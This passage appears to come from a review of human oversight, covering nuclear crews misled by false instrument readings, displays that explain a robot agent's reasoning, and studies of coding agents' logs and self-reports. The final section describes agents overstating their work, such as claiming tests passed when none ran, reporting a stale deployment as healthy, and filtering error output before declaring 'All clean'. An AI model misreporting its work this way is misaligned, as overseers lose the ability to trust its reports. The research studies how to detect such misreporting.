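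Three other crews gave the order after 18, 23 and 33 minutes. Of the three that never gave it, two had recognised fairly early that the reactor was losing water and concentrated on moving to the procedure for that situation. The third had not understood the problem when the simulation ended, about 40 minutes after the leak began. In another crew, the supervisor blamed poor cooling and did not accept an operator's proposal to restart the pumps. By then, the full discharge tank and the temperature beyond the valve were both signs of a leak, as they had been at Three Mile Island.

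### Water levels that stopped falling

The project's final report, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), describes a second emergency, in which the steam generators lost their water supply. If a crew can't restore the supply, it has to cool the reactor by "bleed and feed", in which pumps push cold water into the reactor and hot water leaves through the relief valves. Under the written procedure, crews were to start this when the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12 per cent.

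In the hard version of the scenario, two of the three level readings stopped slightly above 12 per cent while the actual levels kept falling to zero, so the readings would never have met the procedure's condition.

Simulator problems left only 10 crews to analyse. All 10 started the emergency cooling before the steam generators were empty when the level readings were accurate, but only three did when the readings were stuck. The other seven met the second limit, 25 minutes after the steam generators had emptied, one of them with a minute to spare. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), a summary of this project and a later American one, reports that none of the 10 crews missed both limits.

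Counting crews that met the early limit gives too favourable a picture of how many saw through the readings:

| How the crew dealt with the levels | Crews | When emergency cooling began |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the readings were wrong and acted | 1 | Before the steam generators emptied |
| Raised the reactor's pressure unintentionally, which met a second written condition | 2 | Before they emptied |
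| Suspected the readings but kept working on the water supply | 2 | 4 and 7 minutes after |
| Read only the current values and noticed nothing wrong | 3 | 6, 9 and 17 minutes after |
| Displayed the trends but did not react to them | 2 | 15 and 24 minutes after |

Two of the three early successes were accidents. One crew started the emergency pumps while it was unsure which procedure to use, and the other had trouble lowering the pressure in the steam generators. Only the third crew started the pumps on time because it had found the fault. Its reactor operator noticed the abnormal levels and persuaded the shift supervisor to act. Expert observers still gave that crew a low score because it waited too long after finding the fault.

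Spotting the fault was also not always enough. In one crew, the operators thought the level readings were wrong, but the supervisor disagreed. Two other crews had trend displays on screen, which plot a reading over time, but were too absorbed in restoring the water supply to act on them. The trends should have made the fault easier to see, because a steam generator that is losing water doesn't suddenly stop emptying.

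The effect of the stuck readings is hard to isolate because the crews were also working on the water supply. Under the procedure, they were to bring in water with another pump, but the experimenters had made that pump too weak to do it in time. The crews were also one operator short, so the person who normally watches the levels had to take over some of the missing operator's work. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it is impossible to tell whether the competing task or the false levels had more influence.

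The experiment's design also helped the crews to recover. For those that had managed to get water flowing, the experimenters later shut down the weak pump, which removed the competing task. By then the level trends were flat lines at different heights, a much plainer sign of failed instruments. With only 10 crews, a perfect score on the later limit is weak evidence that such failures are rare. If one crew in four would normally fail, 10 crews in a row would still all succeed about 6 per cent of the time:

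0.75¹⁰ = 0.056

### A false flow that every crew questioned

American crews did much better with a different false reading. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) tested four crews on a simulator at a U.S. plant. In one scenario the steam generators again lost their main water supply, and three of the four backup pumps failed. The fourth pump started and the panel showed full flow from it, but somebody had left a recirculation valve open and none of the water reached the steam generator. The control room did not show that valve's position.

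All four crews noticed that the water level kept falling in the steam generator that was supposedly receiving full flow. Three suspected the recirculation valve and sent someone to check it. The fourth didn't discover the open valve but still concluded that it needed the emergency cooling. The crews started the cooling between 10 and 17 minutes after the reactor shut down, well within the 45 minutes allowed, but Forester and colleagues think they would have started earlier without the false flow reading.

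The American crews had two advantages over the crews at Halden. First, a falling steam generator level contradicted the reading of full flow, and anyone watching the steam generator would see both. At Halden, a slightly leaking relief valve produced no such contradiction for the first five minutes. Second, the American crews knew the fault, because operators at their plant had found recirculation valves in the wrong position before and all four crews had trained on similar situations.

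The two advantages occurred together, so the study can't show which mattered more. Four successes are also weak evidence that crews in general would recognize the reading as false. Even if half of all crews would believe it, four crews chosen at random would all question it one time in 16. Still, the result fits the field studies, because the operators looked for a second reading and believed it over the first.

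An attacker who controls a plant's displays could try to remove contradictions between the readings. In 2010 the Stuxnet worm took over centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility while the control room displays showed normal operation. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) reports a pilot experiment on this kind of deception at the Idaho National Laboratory. Two operators, working as one crew, responded to several simulated accidents in which the reactor lost cooling water. In some scenarios the readings were true, and in others selected indicators falsely looked normal.

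The core had enough cooling in every scenario, but automatic safety systems also acted, so this doesn't show that the operators knew the reactor's real condition. In a few scenarios they noticed that something was wrong with the indicators, and after one they joked that it might be a cyber-attack. Their ratings of workload and performance did not differ significantly between true and false readings. However, the scenarios with true readings came first, while the operators were still having trouble finding the right panels, and this may have hidden any harm from the false readings.

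### Deadlines and deliberately hard scenarios

Whether a crew counts as failing depends heavily on the time limit. The table shows results under other limits for the crews with the leaking relief valve.

| Time limit for closing the block valve | Passed when the panel showed "closed" | Passed when it showed "open" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 5 minutes (the limit used) | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
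| 20 minutes | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| 35 minutes | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

Crews with the accurate indication do better under every time limit, but the false indication looks much less harmful with a limit of 35 minutes than with a limit of five. Even at 35 minutes, the failures in the table include the two crews that recognised the leak and dealt with it through another procedure.

The time limits in the Halden scenarios came mostly from how quickly trainers expected a crew to work. They were often stricter than the limits safety analysts normally use, and missing one didn't mean the core would melt. The American study would have allowed only 13 minutes for the emergency cooling if a crew had left the reactor to shut down automatically, because the steam generators would then have held less water. Two of the four crews took longer than that. They might have worked faster under the shorter limit,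 but the same performance could easily have produced a much worse overall result.

The failure rates also say little about how often false readings cause trouble in real plants. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions* describes some of the scenarios as plausible but rare, with far more difficulties than analysts usually include. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The NRC's analysts had assumed that a relief valve opens once a year in each reactor and sticks 2 per cent of the time. Suppose its position sensor also falsely shows "closed" in one of every 100 of those cases. If every crew then missed the leak, the number of missed leaks per reactor per year would be:

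1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

That is once in 5,000 years of reactor operation. The experiment covers only the last step in this sequence, the crew's response after both the valve and its sensor have failed.

Many of the specialist teams clearly underestimated the chance that a crew would miss the five-minute limit, although they knew that the panel would falsely show the valve as closed. One team put the chance at 2.5 per cent, but all seven crews missed the limit. People who know that a reading is false may well underestimate how convincing it looks to a crew that doesn't.

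### When a written step relies on a false reading

At a typical step in an emergency procedure, the crew checks a value and, depending on the result, continues or switches to another procedure. If the value is false, the crew can follow every step correctly and still end up in the wrong procedure.

One example is the broken steam generator tube at Halden. Such a break normally causes high radiation readings on the steam side, and crews who find those readings at one step must go to the tube-rupture procedure. In the hard version, a steam pipe broke at almost the same time and the remaining radiation indications failed without the crew's knowledge. Under that step, the crews were then supposed to continue as if no tube had broken.

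Seven of the 14 crews failed to find and isolate the damaged steam generator within 25 minutes. In the easier version, with working radiation readings and a limit of 20 minutes, only one crew failed. The average time rose from about 16 minutes in the easier version to 27 in the harder one, though the broken steam pipe probably caused some of the delay.

All 14 crews eventually reached the correct diagnosis, most of them without help from the conditions written in the procedure. They noticed that the water level in one steam generator was rising and worked out what it meant. Operators who could only follow instructions would not have done this. However, some crews saw the abnormal level on their first pass through the procedure but continued because they had satisfied the wording of the radiation step.

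Bye and colleagues saw the same conflict between wording and purpose in the procedure step meant to catch the leaking relief valve. The step told the crew to check that the reactor's pressure was increasing. Pressure should recover quickly after a relief valve closes properly, but here it was steady or rising slowly. The crews attributed this to the cooling they were already doing and moved on, although the instructions beside the step would have directed them to the valve's discharge tank.

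Two of the seven crews never reached that check. The procedure had two almost identical steps for lowering the pressure, one using the spray and the other using the relief valve, and only the second led to the check. These crews opened the relief valve while still on the spray step, so the procedure did not direct them to the check.

Some crews also followed the procedure literally after they had understood the problem. About 15 minutes after the leak began, one crew concluded that the reactor was losing water. At around 30 minutes, its supervisor decided to change procedures but wanted to meet the written condition for doing so first. The crew therefore let a safety margin fall outside its permitted range, although it could foresee this. Bye and colleagues suggest that some crews cope with stress by following the text literally, which reduces how much they have to think.

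Following a procedure literally can also go wrong when the readings are accurate. In the American study, one crew saw the reactor's pressure falling because a relief valve on a steam generator had opened. The crew had noticed steam leaving that generator but did not connect the two. It followed the procedure word for word, switched to the wrong procedure and kept releasing steam for about another 10 minutes.

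Operators still have good reasons to rely on procedures. The two operators in the Idaho pilot told Adams and colleagues that their job in an emergency is to follow the procedures and keep the plant safe, and that they leave most diagnosis until the plant is stable. They spent the first day trying to diagnose each fault, then switched to following the procedures because that was closer to how they work. The reactor stayed safe throughout. A crew that departs from a written limit whenever a reading looks odd will sometimes do so when the reading is right, and an operator under pressure can misdiagnose a fault.

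If a procedure has a second condition based on a different instrument, a crew can keep to it even when one reading is false. The procedure for losing the steam generators' water also told crews to start the emergency cooling if the reactor's pressure rose too high, a condition that did not depend on the stuck level readings. However, the pressure normally gets that high only after the steam generators are empty, so this condition could hardly help a crew meet the early limit.

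### Mismatched names and computerised procedures

A procedure can also fail when its words don't match the panel. The isolation valve at Three Mile Island had one name in the procedures and another on its label.

Few studies have tested this problem directly, and none of the simulator studies described here compared crews whose procedures used the panel's names with crews whose procedures used different ones. The closest evidence concerns a conflict between a procedure and the crews' usual practice. Operators at Halden had learned to release steam carefully, because a large release can trigger automatic protection, but one emergency step required the maximum rate. In the easier tube-rupture scenario, four of the 14 crews triggered the protection, and one of them missed the time limit as a result. The operators could find the right controls, so this result provides little evidence about the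 effect of a wrong name.

A proper test would give two groups of operators the same panel and the same emergency, and change only the names in the procedure. It would need to record delays as well as wrong actions, since an operator who knows the plant may pause before choosing the right valve. It should also include operators who are new to the panel, because a newcomer or a crew in a recently rebuilt control room may have trouble where someone who has used both names for years would probably manage.

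Computerised procedures create a different risk. With a paper procedure, the operator reads the level and compares it with the 12 per cent threshold. A computerised procedure may make the comparison itself and report that the condition is not met. If the sensor has stuck at 13 per cent while the true level has fallen below 12, that report is wrong, but it agrees with the level on the panel because both come from the same sensor.

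Few experiments have tested this directly either. The American scenario with the false flow reading came closest. The plant computer had a display meant to warn crews when the steam generators could no longer cool the reactor, but it used the false reading and gave no warning. All four crews still started the right procedure, after their technical advisers confirmed that the conditions for it were met. Crews might find it harder to overrule a computerised procedure that shows a condition as not met than to act without a warning. Forester and colleagues also had no comparison group with a working display.

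Paper procedures don't guarantee that anyone will notice the fault, since most of the Halden crews could see the stuck levels and still waited. An experiment could compare paper and computerised procedures by giving each to a separate group, with the same stuck sensor, and timing how long each group takes to doubt the reading.

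## Displays of a robot's reasoning, 2014 to 2018

When a computerised procedure reports that a condition is not met, it doesn't show the operator the reading behind that result. People who supervise robots have a similar problem. A robot may combine maps, orders and sensor readings before it proposes a route, and if the screen shows only the route, the supervisor has little basis for accepting or rejecting it. In 2014, researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida proposed that the screen also show why the robot chose the route and what outcome it predicts.

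### What the agent should show

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines "transparency" as how well a display helps a person understand an agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. It divides this information into three levels, which the table applies to an imaginary supply robot.

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
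| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed actions | Going to the depot by the north road |
| 2 | Its reasons and the limits it is working within | The south road is flooded |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, with the uncertainty | Arrival in 40 to 55 minutes |

The levels follow Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which distinguishes noticing what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next, each building on the one before. Chen and colleagues do not require the levels of a display to build on each other in this way. They suggest that in an emergency a supervisor may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

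Chen and colleagues argued for showing the reasons so that a supervisor can check them. For example, a planning system may choose a route using a weather report. If the supervisor can see that the report is very old, they have grounds to doubt the plan, even if it looks sensible on the map. Chen and colleagues also wanted agents to indicate what information they lacked. A robot about to cross dangerous ground should alert the supervisor if it lacks information about where it could shelter from enemy fire.

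The displays were meant to help supervisors accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones, not to make them trust agents more. Chen and colleagues write that revealing more about an unreliable agent should make people trust it less. Rejecting a bad plan isn't always enough, because the supervisor may replace it with another bad one.

The third level is probably the hardest to display well, because people often misread probabilities. Raising the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks like a small change, but it cuts failures from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100. Chen and colleagues suggest ranges or graphics instead of bare numbers, though they admit that the research is far from clear. In one air traffic control experiment they review, colours and symbols showing uncertainty helped people, but adding the planes' projected paths did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Extra information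 also takes time to read, so they call for experiments on whether transparent displays increase workload.

### The convoy task

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested the second level, the agent's reasons, in two experiments. Each had 60 participants, recruited through a university. Five recruits across the two experiments fell asleep and were replaced. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of their own vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour, and the participant could accept it or keep to the planned route. Participants also had to watch camera views for threats, read messages from a commander and answer questions about the situation.

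Icons on the map marked possible hazards, such as a bomb, fog or heavy traffic. The commander then sent messages confirming a hazard or reporting that it had cleared. Messages for other units appeared in the same place, so participants had to pick out the relevant ones.

Each participant completed three missions of about half an hour, with six recommendations in each. Two of the six recommendations in each mission were wrong, and the commander's messages contained the information needed to reject them.

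Wright and colleagues randomly assigned 20 people to each of three displays:

- **No reasons:** the agent recommended a detour without explaining why.
- **Reasons:** the agent also named the hazard, for example a possible bomb.
- **Reasons and time:** the agent also showed how many hours ago it had received the information.

All three groups had enough information to choose the right route without the agent's help. The agent's reasons could still remind participants what to check. A participant who saw that the agent was avoiding fog could look for a message about fog, but one who wasn't given the reason had to work out which icon and message related to the recommendation.

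### Reasons helped, but adding the time did not

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the planned route but not on the detour. Participants who saw no reasons accepted an average of 3.25 of the 6 wrong recommendations (54 per cent). Those who saw reasons accepted 1.14 (19 per cent). Those who saw both reasons and the time accepted 2.65 (44 per cent), significantly more than those who saw reasons alone (p = 0.016).

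The reasons evidently helped participants tell good advice from bad, rather than simply making them more suspicious of the agent. Participants who were given reasons rejected 9 per cent of its correct recommendations, compared with 7 per cent in the group without reasons.

Participants varied widely around the averages. Seventeen of the 60 accepted none of the six wrong recommendations, and 15 of those 17 had seen reasons. Eight accepted all six, and six of those eight had not seen reasons.

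Wright and colleagues treat accepting a wrong recommendation as a sign of complacency, but they had told participants in this experiment that the detour was at least as safe as the planned route. Someone who wasn't sure whether a bomb was still there could sensibly take the detour to be cautious. Some of the wrong acceptances may therefore not have been careless, though this can't explain the differences between the groups, since all three received the same instruction.

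### Why the time may have hurt

Wright and colleagues added the time to encourage participants to question the quality of the information. They think it had the opposite effect because its meaning was ambiguous. The number of hours did not indicate how confident the agent was, and participants who didn't know how to interpret it may have deferred to the recommendation.

This is plausible because the age of a report is useful only to someone who knows how quickly the situation changes. After four hours, reported fog may well have lifted, but a reported bomb could still be there. Similarly, volunteers in Bryant and Smith's experiment could not work out where their friends were now just from knowing that the soldiers' map was 10 seconds late. The time in the convoy messages was also not the true age of the data, because it was counted from when the agent received the information and left out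 any delay between someone seeing the hazard and the report arriving.

There are at least two other explanations. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, analysed eye movements and responses and concluded that participants with the most information were more likely overwhelmed than complacent. But participants' ratings in the first convoy experiment don't fit this very well. Those who saw the time reported less time pressure than those with reasons alone (an average of 46 against 62) and less frustration (34 against 49). These differences are only weak evidence, because neither rating passed the stricter statistical test Wright and colleagues set for comparing six ratings at once.

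The participants who saw the time may instead have paid less attention to the routes. They scored highest on questions about what was around the convoy, and Wright and colleagues suspect they did so by neglecting other tasks. That would be consistent with the lower time pressure, but it doesn't explain why seeing a number of hours would shift their attention.

To choose between these explanations, an experimenter could show one group the report's age in hours and another group a judgement about whether the report is still reliable. Chen and colleagues describe a display by Rovira and colleagues that took the second approach, using green, yellow and red to rate the reliability of each kind of information based partly on its age. When the task became demanding, performance fell less among people who had these ratings than among people who did not. The ratings also reflected other factors, such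 as the effect of weather on sensors, so the result does not isolate the benefit of presenting age this way.

### When the map showed both routes

In the second experiment, another 60 people saw hazards on both the planned route and the detour. The agent's reasons were also longer, listing each hazard with a high, medium or low weight, such as a possible bomb (high), a possible sniper (medium) and dense fog (low). The third group saw a separate time for each hazard.

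The table shows the average results from both experiments. A participant who accepted every recommendation would have made 12 correct decisions out of 18.

| Map and display | Wrong advice accepted, out of 6 | Correct advice rejected, out of 12 | Correct decisions, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route only, no reasons | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.10 |
| Planned route only, reasons | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.70 |
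| Planned route only, reasons and time | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.70 |
| Both routes, no reasons | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.20 |
| Both routes, reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.30 |
| Both routes, reasons and time | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.40 |

When the map showed both routes, showing the reasons made almost no difference. The group that saw the time accepted the most wrong advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. The second experiment therefore confirmed neither the benefit of showing the reasons nor the harm from showing the time.

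When shown no reasons, participants who saw both routes on the fuller map were readier to overrule the agent than those in the first experiment, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted only 1 in 6 wrong recommendations, down from more than 3 in 6, but they also rejected 31 per cent of the correct ones, up from 7 per cent. Overall, they made slightly fewer correct decisions. This comparison is between different groups of people, and weighing two routes may have been a harder task.

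Individual differences also mattered more in the second experiment. Wright and colleagues had measured how prone participants were to complacency by asking about their attitudes to automation. When the agent gave no reasons, people with high and low scores rejected about the same number of wrong recommendations. When it gave reasons, those less prone to complacency rejected more wrong recommendations than the others did. Displaying reasons probably helps mainly the people who stop to check them.

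### Workload and trust

Participants' overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three displays in either experiment. In the first experiment, all three groups took about eight seconds on average to decide. In the second, the groups that saw reasons took about 12.5 seconds and the group that did not took 10.9. This difference was not statistically significant and may be partly due to the longer messages.

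Wright and colleagues also measured pupil size, since pupils tend to widen when people think harder. In the second experiment, the group that saw no reasons had wider pupils on average, which suggests that the reasons may have saved some mental effort. But pupil size varies between people, and two other eye measures showed no clear difference between the groups.

In the first experiment, the group with reasons alone accepted the least wrong advice but gave the agent its lowest ratings for both trust and ease of use. Its average trust score was 54 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 59 in the group without reasons and 62 in the group that saw the time. Only the difference between 54 and 62 was statistically significant.

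These ratings fit Chen and colleagues' view that a transparent display can rightly reduce trust, since RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time. They also show a danger in choosing a display by asking people which one they prefer, because a designer who did that here would probably have rejected the most effective of the three.

### Better decisions about unmanned vehicles

More transparency also helped in a similar experiment, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (UxV means any unmanned vehicle). Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. For each mission, an agent recommended a preferred plan and a second choice. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or intelligence reports.

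As transparency increased, participants performed better, trusted the agent more and found it easier to use, while their workload and response times did not increase. Everyone worked at all three levels, so the improvement can't be due to differences in ability between groups, as it could be in the convoy experiments, which had only 20 people in each group.

The two agents were wrong about equally often, in 38 per cent of the missions here and 33 per cent of the convoy recommendations, so their reliability doesn't explain the different results. The second plan may have helped, because participants could compare it with the first. In the convoy task, the only alternative to the agent's recommendation was to stay on the planned route.

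What "more transparency" means also depends on what the designer adds. An added explanation of a recommendation may have a very different effect from an added number that people don't know how to use. Trust doesn't work as a common measure of success either. It rose along with performance in the unmanned-vehicle experiment, but in the first convoy experiment it was lowest in the group that performed best.

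### How general the benefit is

Chen, Barnes and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from two Army projects, one on a robot that accompanies soldiers on foot and the other on a planning system for a person supervising several unmanned vehicles. They reported that people's performance consistently improved as the agents became more transparent. This can't be a general rule, because performance did not keep improving in the first convoy experiment and barely changed in the second.

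A later review, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018), covered work on agents that manage several robots and agents that recommend plans. It concluded that the three-level model remained an effective tool for calibrating trust. Chen and Wright co-wrote both of these favourable assessments and also worked on the original model and the convoy experiments, so they know the research well, but their assessments don't independently confirm it.

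The evidence better supports the narrower claim that reasons help when supervisors have other information to compare them with, but would otherwise have trouble knowing what to check. Reasons added little in the second convoy experiment, where the map already showed much more. Similarly, the graphics that Lau and colleagues tested helped reactor crews only with events that the procedures didn't cover.

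The reasons participants saw in the convoy experiments were also unusually dependable, because the experimenters wrote the messages to match the simulated agent's logic. If a message gave fog as the reason for a detour, a participant who learned that the fog had cleared could confidently reject the detour. Participants could also use the commander's messages to identify the wrong recommendations. A real planning system may make errors that its stated reasons don't expose, such as miscalculating the length of a route.

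A system that generates its own explanation may state a reason that didn't produce its recommendation. Suppose a controller in the caretaker's building starts the pump on a timer but always displays "level low" as the reason. On days when the tank happens to be low, the caretaker will check the reason, find it correct and trust the controller more. But the controller never uses the level, so it won't start the pump early if the tank runs dry between scheduled times.

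## Logs and reports from language-model agents, 2025 and 2026

Programmers and office workers now use agents that run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Much of what a supervisor sees is text that the model has written about its own work. The experimenters wrote accurate messages for the convoy task, but nobody does this for these agents.

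### What the supervisor sees

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, such as adding a pizza to a shopping cart. The agent proposes a plan, which the user can edit, and then clicks through the website. As it works, one side of the screen shows descriptions of its actions and summaries of groups of actions, and the other shows a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots. When the agent finishes, it writes a final answer.

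A coding agent's screen usually has more text and fewer pictures. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for the surrounding software to take an action such as opening a file or running a command. The table shows who produces each part of the display.

| On the screen | Who produces it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent | It can stay in place after the agent changes course |
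| Task list | The agent writes and ticks the items, and the software displays them | The agent can tick an item without doing it |
| Running commentary | The agent | It can present a guess as a result |
| Tool calls and their results | The software | A result can be out of date minutes later |
| Screenshots | The software | The page can change after the picture |
| Final self-report | The agent | It can leave out or misstate what happened |

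An agent's plan can easily become a stale display. Suppose an agent writes a five-step plan for moving a website to a new server, finds at the second step that the server has no database, and starts installing one. Unless the agent rewrites the plan or the software marks it as old, the five steps stay on the screen, and a user who returns and reads them will have the wrong idea of what the agent is doing. A tick in the task list is no more reliable, because it is closer to a command indication than to a measurement of the work.

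Agents abandon their plans often enough that a display of the plan could mislead a supervisor. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, agents left an average of 28 per cent of their planned steps undone. In 535 sessions the agent had both a task list and a plan in ordinary prose, and the two matched poorly, scoring 0.275 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Agents typically wrote the list early, in terms of the user's request, and the prose plan later, after reading the code.

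Two people who tried Magentic-UI liked how it changed its plan when it ran into trouble, but three asked to be shown more clearly what had changed.

### Comparing the plan, the log and the self-report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's analysis, published in September 2026, covers 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, with 355,942 tool calls in total. About 83 per cent of the sessions used Claude Code. To compare the plan, the execution log and the self-report, they sorted every planned step, logged action and claim into six types, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command.

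To illustrate their measures, suppose a shop owner asks an agent to correct the dates on the shop's invoices. The agent plans to look up the date format online, read the code, edit it and run the tests. It then starts by reading a file and makes ten tool calls in all, seven to read files and three to edit them. It never goes online or runs a test. At the end it writes, "I looked up the date format, edited the code and ran the tests."

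Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. This agent carried out two of its four planned steps, in the planned order:

1 − 2/4 = 0.5

Omission is the share of logged actions that the self-report does not refer to. Only the claim about editing matches anything in the log, and each claim can match only one action, so the self-report leaves out nine of the ten:

9/10 = 0.9

Repair measures whether the self-report resembles the plan more than the log. All three of its claimed actions appear in the plan in the same order, but only one appears in the log:

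3/3 − 1/3 = 0.67

A positive result means the self-report is closer to the plan. If the agent had written "I read the code and edited it", both claims would be true and repair would fall to 0, but omission would still be 0.8. The omission score is therefore nearly the same for an accurate self-report as for one with two false claims.

### Why omission is not deception

In the real sessions, average omission was 0.906, so a self-report matched about one action in eleven. Omission was high mostly because sessions contained many more actions than self-reports contained claims. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical self-report made four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, four claims can cover at most 7 per cent of 59 actions. For example, if an agent accurately writes "I read all 30 files in the folder", only one of the 30 reads counts as reported.

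In one test, a language model read only the agent's self-report and tried to list the agent's actions. It scored an average of 0.20 out of 1, and 0.14 in the typical session. Omissions lower the score even when every listed action is correct, so a reader who correctly listed four actions from a log of 59, and nothing else, would score only 0.13. The low score shows that self-reports leave out much of what the agent did, as summaries usually do.

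Few supervisors would want all 59 actions in the summary. To call an omission deceptive, an investigator would need to show that the agent left out something the user needed and did so to mislead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not measure either, and they say their results do not show intent. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

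### Self-reports that drift back to the plan

Repair is more interesting because it shows whether a self-report is closer to the agent's plan or to the log of its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could calculate it for 2,327 sessions. Self-reports were not generally closer to the plan in these sessions. The typical score was zero, and 39 per cent of the scores were positive. But repair rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Self-reports were closer to the log when agents followed the plan exactly, and closer to the plan when agents departed from it most.

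Part of this rise follows from how repair is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything the self-report shares with the plan is also in the log. Repair can therefore be positive only if the agent departs from the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found almost the same relationship after adjusting for the lengths of the three records, but that adjustment does not remove this effect.

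The results also can't show that the agents copied their self-reports from their plans. An agent might end most self-reports by saying that it edited the code and ran the tests, because such summaries usually end that way. If it had planned to run tests but skipped them, this stock ending would match the plan better than it matched the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich likewise leave the cause open.

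A self-report can score above zero on repair even if every claim in it is true. Suppose the invoice agent plans to read the code, edit it and run the tests, but actually runs the tests first, then reads and edits. If it reports the three actions in the planned order, it did take all three, but repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33. The shop owner will naturally assume that the tests passed on the edited code, but the result is stale because they ran on the old version.

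### Checking whether the claims are true

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often the claims were false. Where simple rules could not match a claim to the log, a language model judged whether the log supported it. To check the model, they then judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its answers.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
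| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the person agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56 per cent. They would have agreed on about 45 per cent by chance, given how often each answered "supported". Most of the model's errors were claims that it accepted and the person rejected, of which there were 37. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall finding that 35 per cent of claims were unsupported.

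One agent reported that all tests passed, but the only commands in its log searched the text of the test files. Another reported sending its changes to a shared server, but its log ended with a command that only checks which files have changed. In both cases, a supervisor could have found the problem by looking for one particular command in the log.

Yang and colleagues got a more reliable figure by manually checking a random sample from the same collection of sessions. One of them compared each self-report with the agent's earlier records, and another verified the judgements. Of 435 self-reports, 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The similarity to the 35 per cent from the failed check is a coincidence, because that figure is a share of claims rather than of self-reports.

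They also examined 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them. In 69 per cent of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing much of the work. In another 12, the agent had attributed real work or a real result to the wrong version. For example, one agent sent a fix to a website and then reported that the site was "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but it applied to the previous version, and the new one had not started.

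Another agent ran a program that looks for errors in code, but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". Those lines showed that the program had examined 236 files and made no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. The agent's filter could hide error messages, as badly designed alarm logic can, and the agent treated the absence of those messages as evidence that the code had no errors.

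Sorting out a false claim typically took three more messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent activity, not counting the time users spent reading and thinking. These cases include only false claims that users noticed, so they can't show what happens when nobody challenges one.

Automatic checking can work better than it did for Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. Yang and colleagues gave a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the agent's records and a list of the common kinds of false claim. It found 87 per cent of the claims that people had judged unfaithful, and it was right about 91 per cent of the claims it flagged. When they just asked it to look for unfaithful claims, it found only 60 per cent. But the people who wrote the list had also judged the claims, so the checker may agree less well with other people's judgements.

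Claims of success seem to need more checking than admissions of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a test in which coding agents build other agents. Nine of the builders' final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. Another 21 reports admitted that the work was unfinished or had failed, and none of them conflicted with the records. If one in ten admissions were false, 21 admissions would still all be true about 11 per cent of the time, so the result doesn't show that admissions are always reliable. But it suggests that a supervisor with little time should check claims of completion first.

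### What a reader can learn from the self-report

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* measures what self-reports omit by using questions about the state of the work instead of counting actions. A language model wrote 4,799 questions based on the full records of 37 coding tasks. A model then tried to answer them from different parts of those records.

| What the model could read | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's self-reports | 52.0% |
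| Everything that had appeared in the terminal window | 73.6% |
| The full record, including text that never appeared on the screen | 92.7% |

In one case, an agent had worked out that its change could cause a server error on some websites. A person who changed their password and then used another device would see the error instead of being logged out. The agent never mentioned this in its self-reports, so a supervisor who relied on them would have had no reason to ask about it. But when the researchers asked agents such questions directly, the answers were 93.6 per cent correct.

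The gap remained in the 30 tasks where the agent's final code passed tests that the agent had not seen. On those tasks, the model scored 57 per cent when it read the self-reports and 92 per cent when it read the full record. Two people examined a sample of the missing facts and estimated that more than half of the gap came from things the agent had mentioned in too little detail.

The self-reports scored lower than the full record only partly because they were short. When a model with access to the full record rewrote them at about the same length, scores rose by about 8 percentage points. But the questions came from the full record, and many may concern details that no supervisor needs. Two models therefore picked out the questions relevant to supervision. On the 125 questions that both picked, scores were 55 per cent from the self-reports and 91 per cent from the full record. No human supervisors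 took the test, so it measures what information was available rather than what people would have noticed.

### People checking a browsing agent

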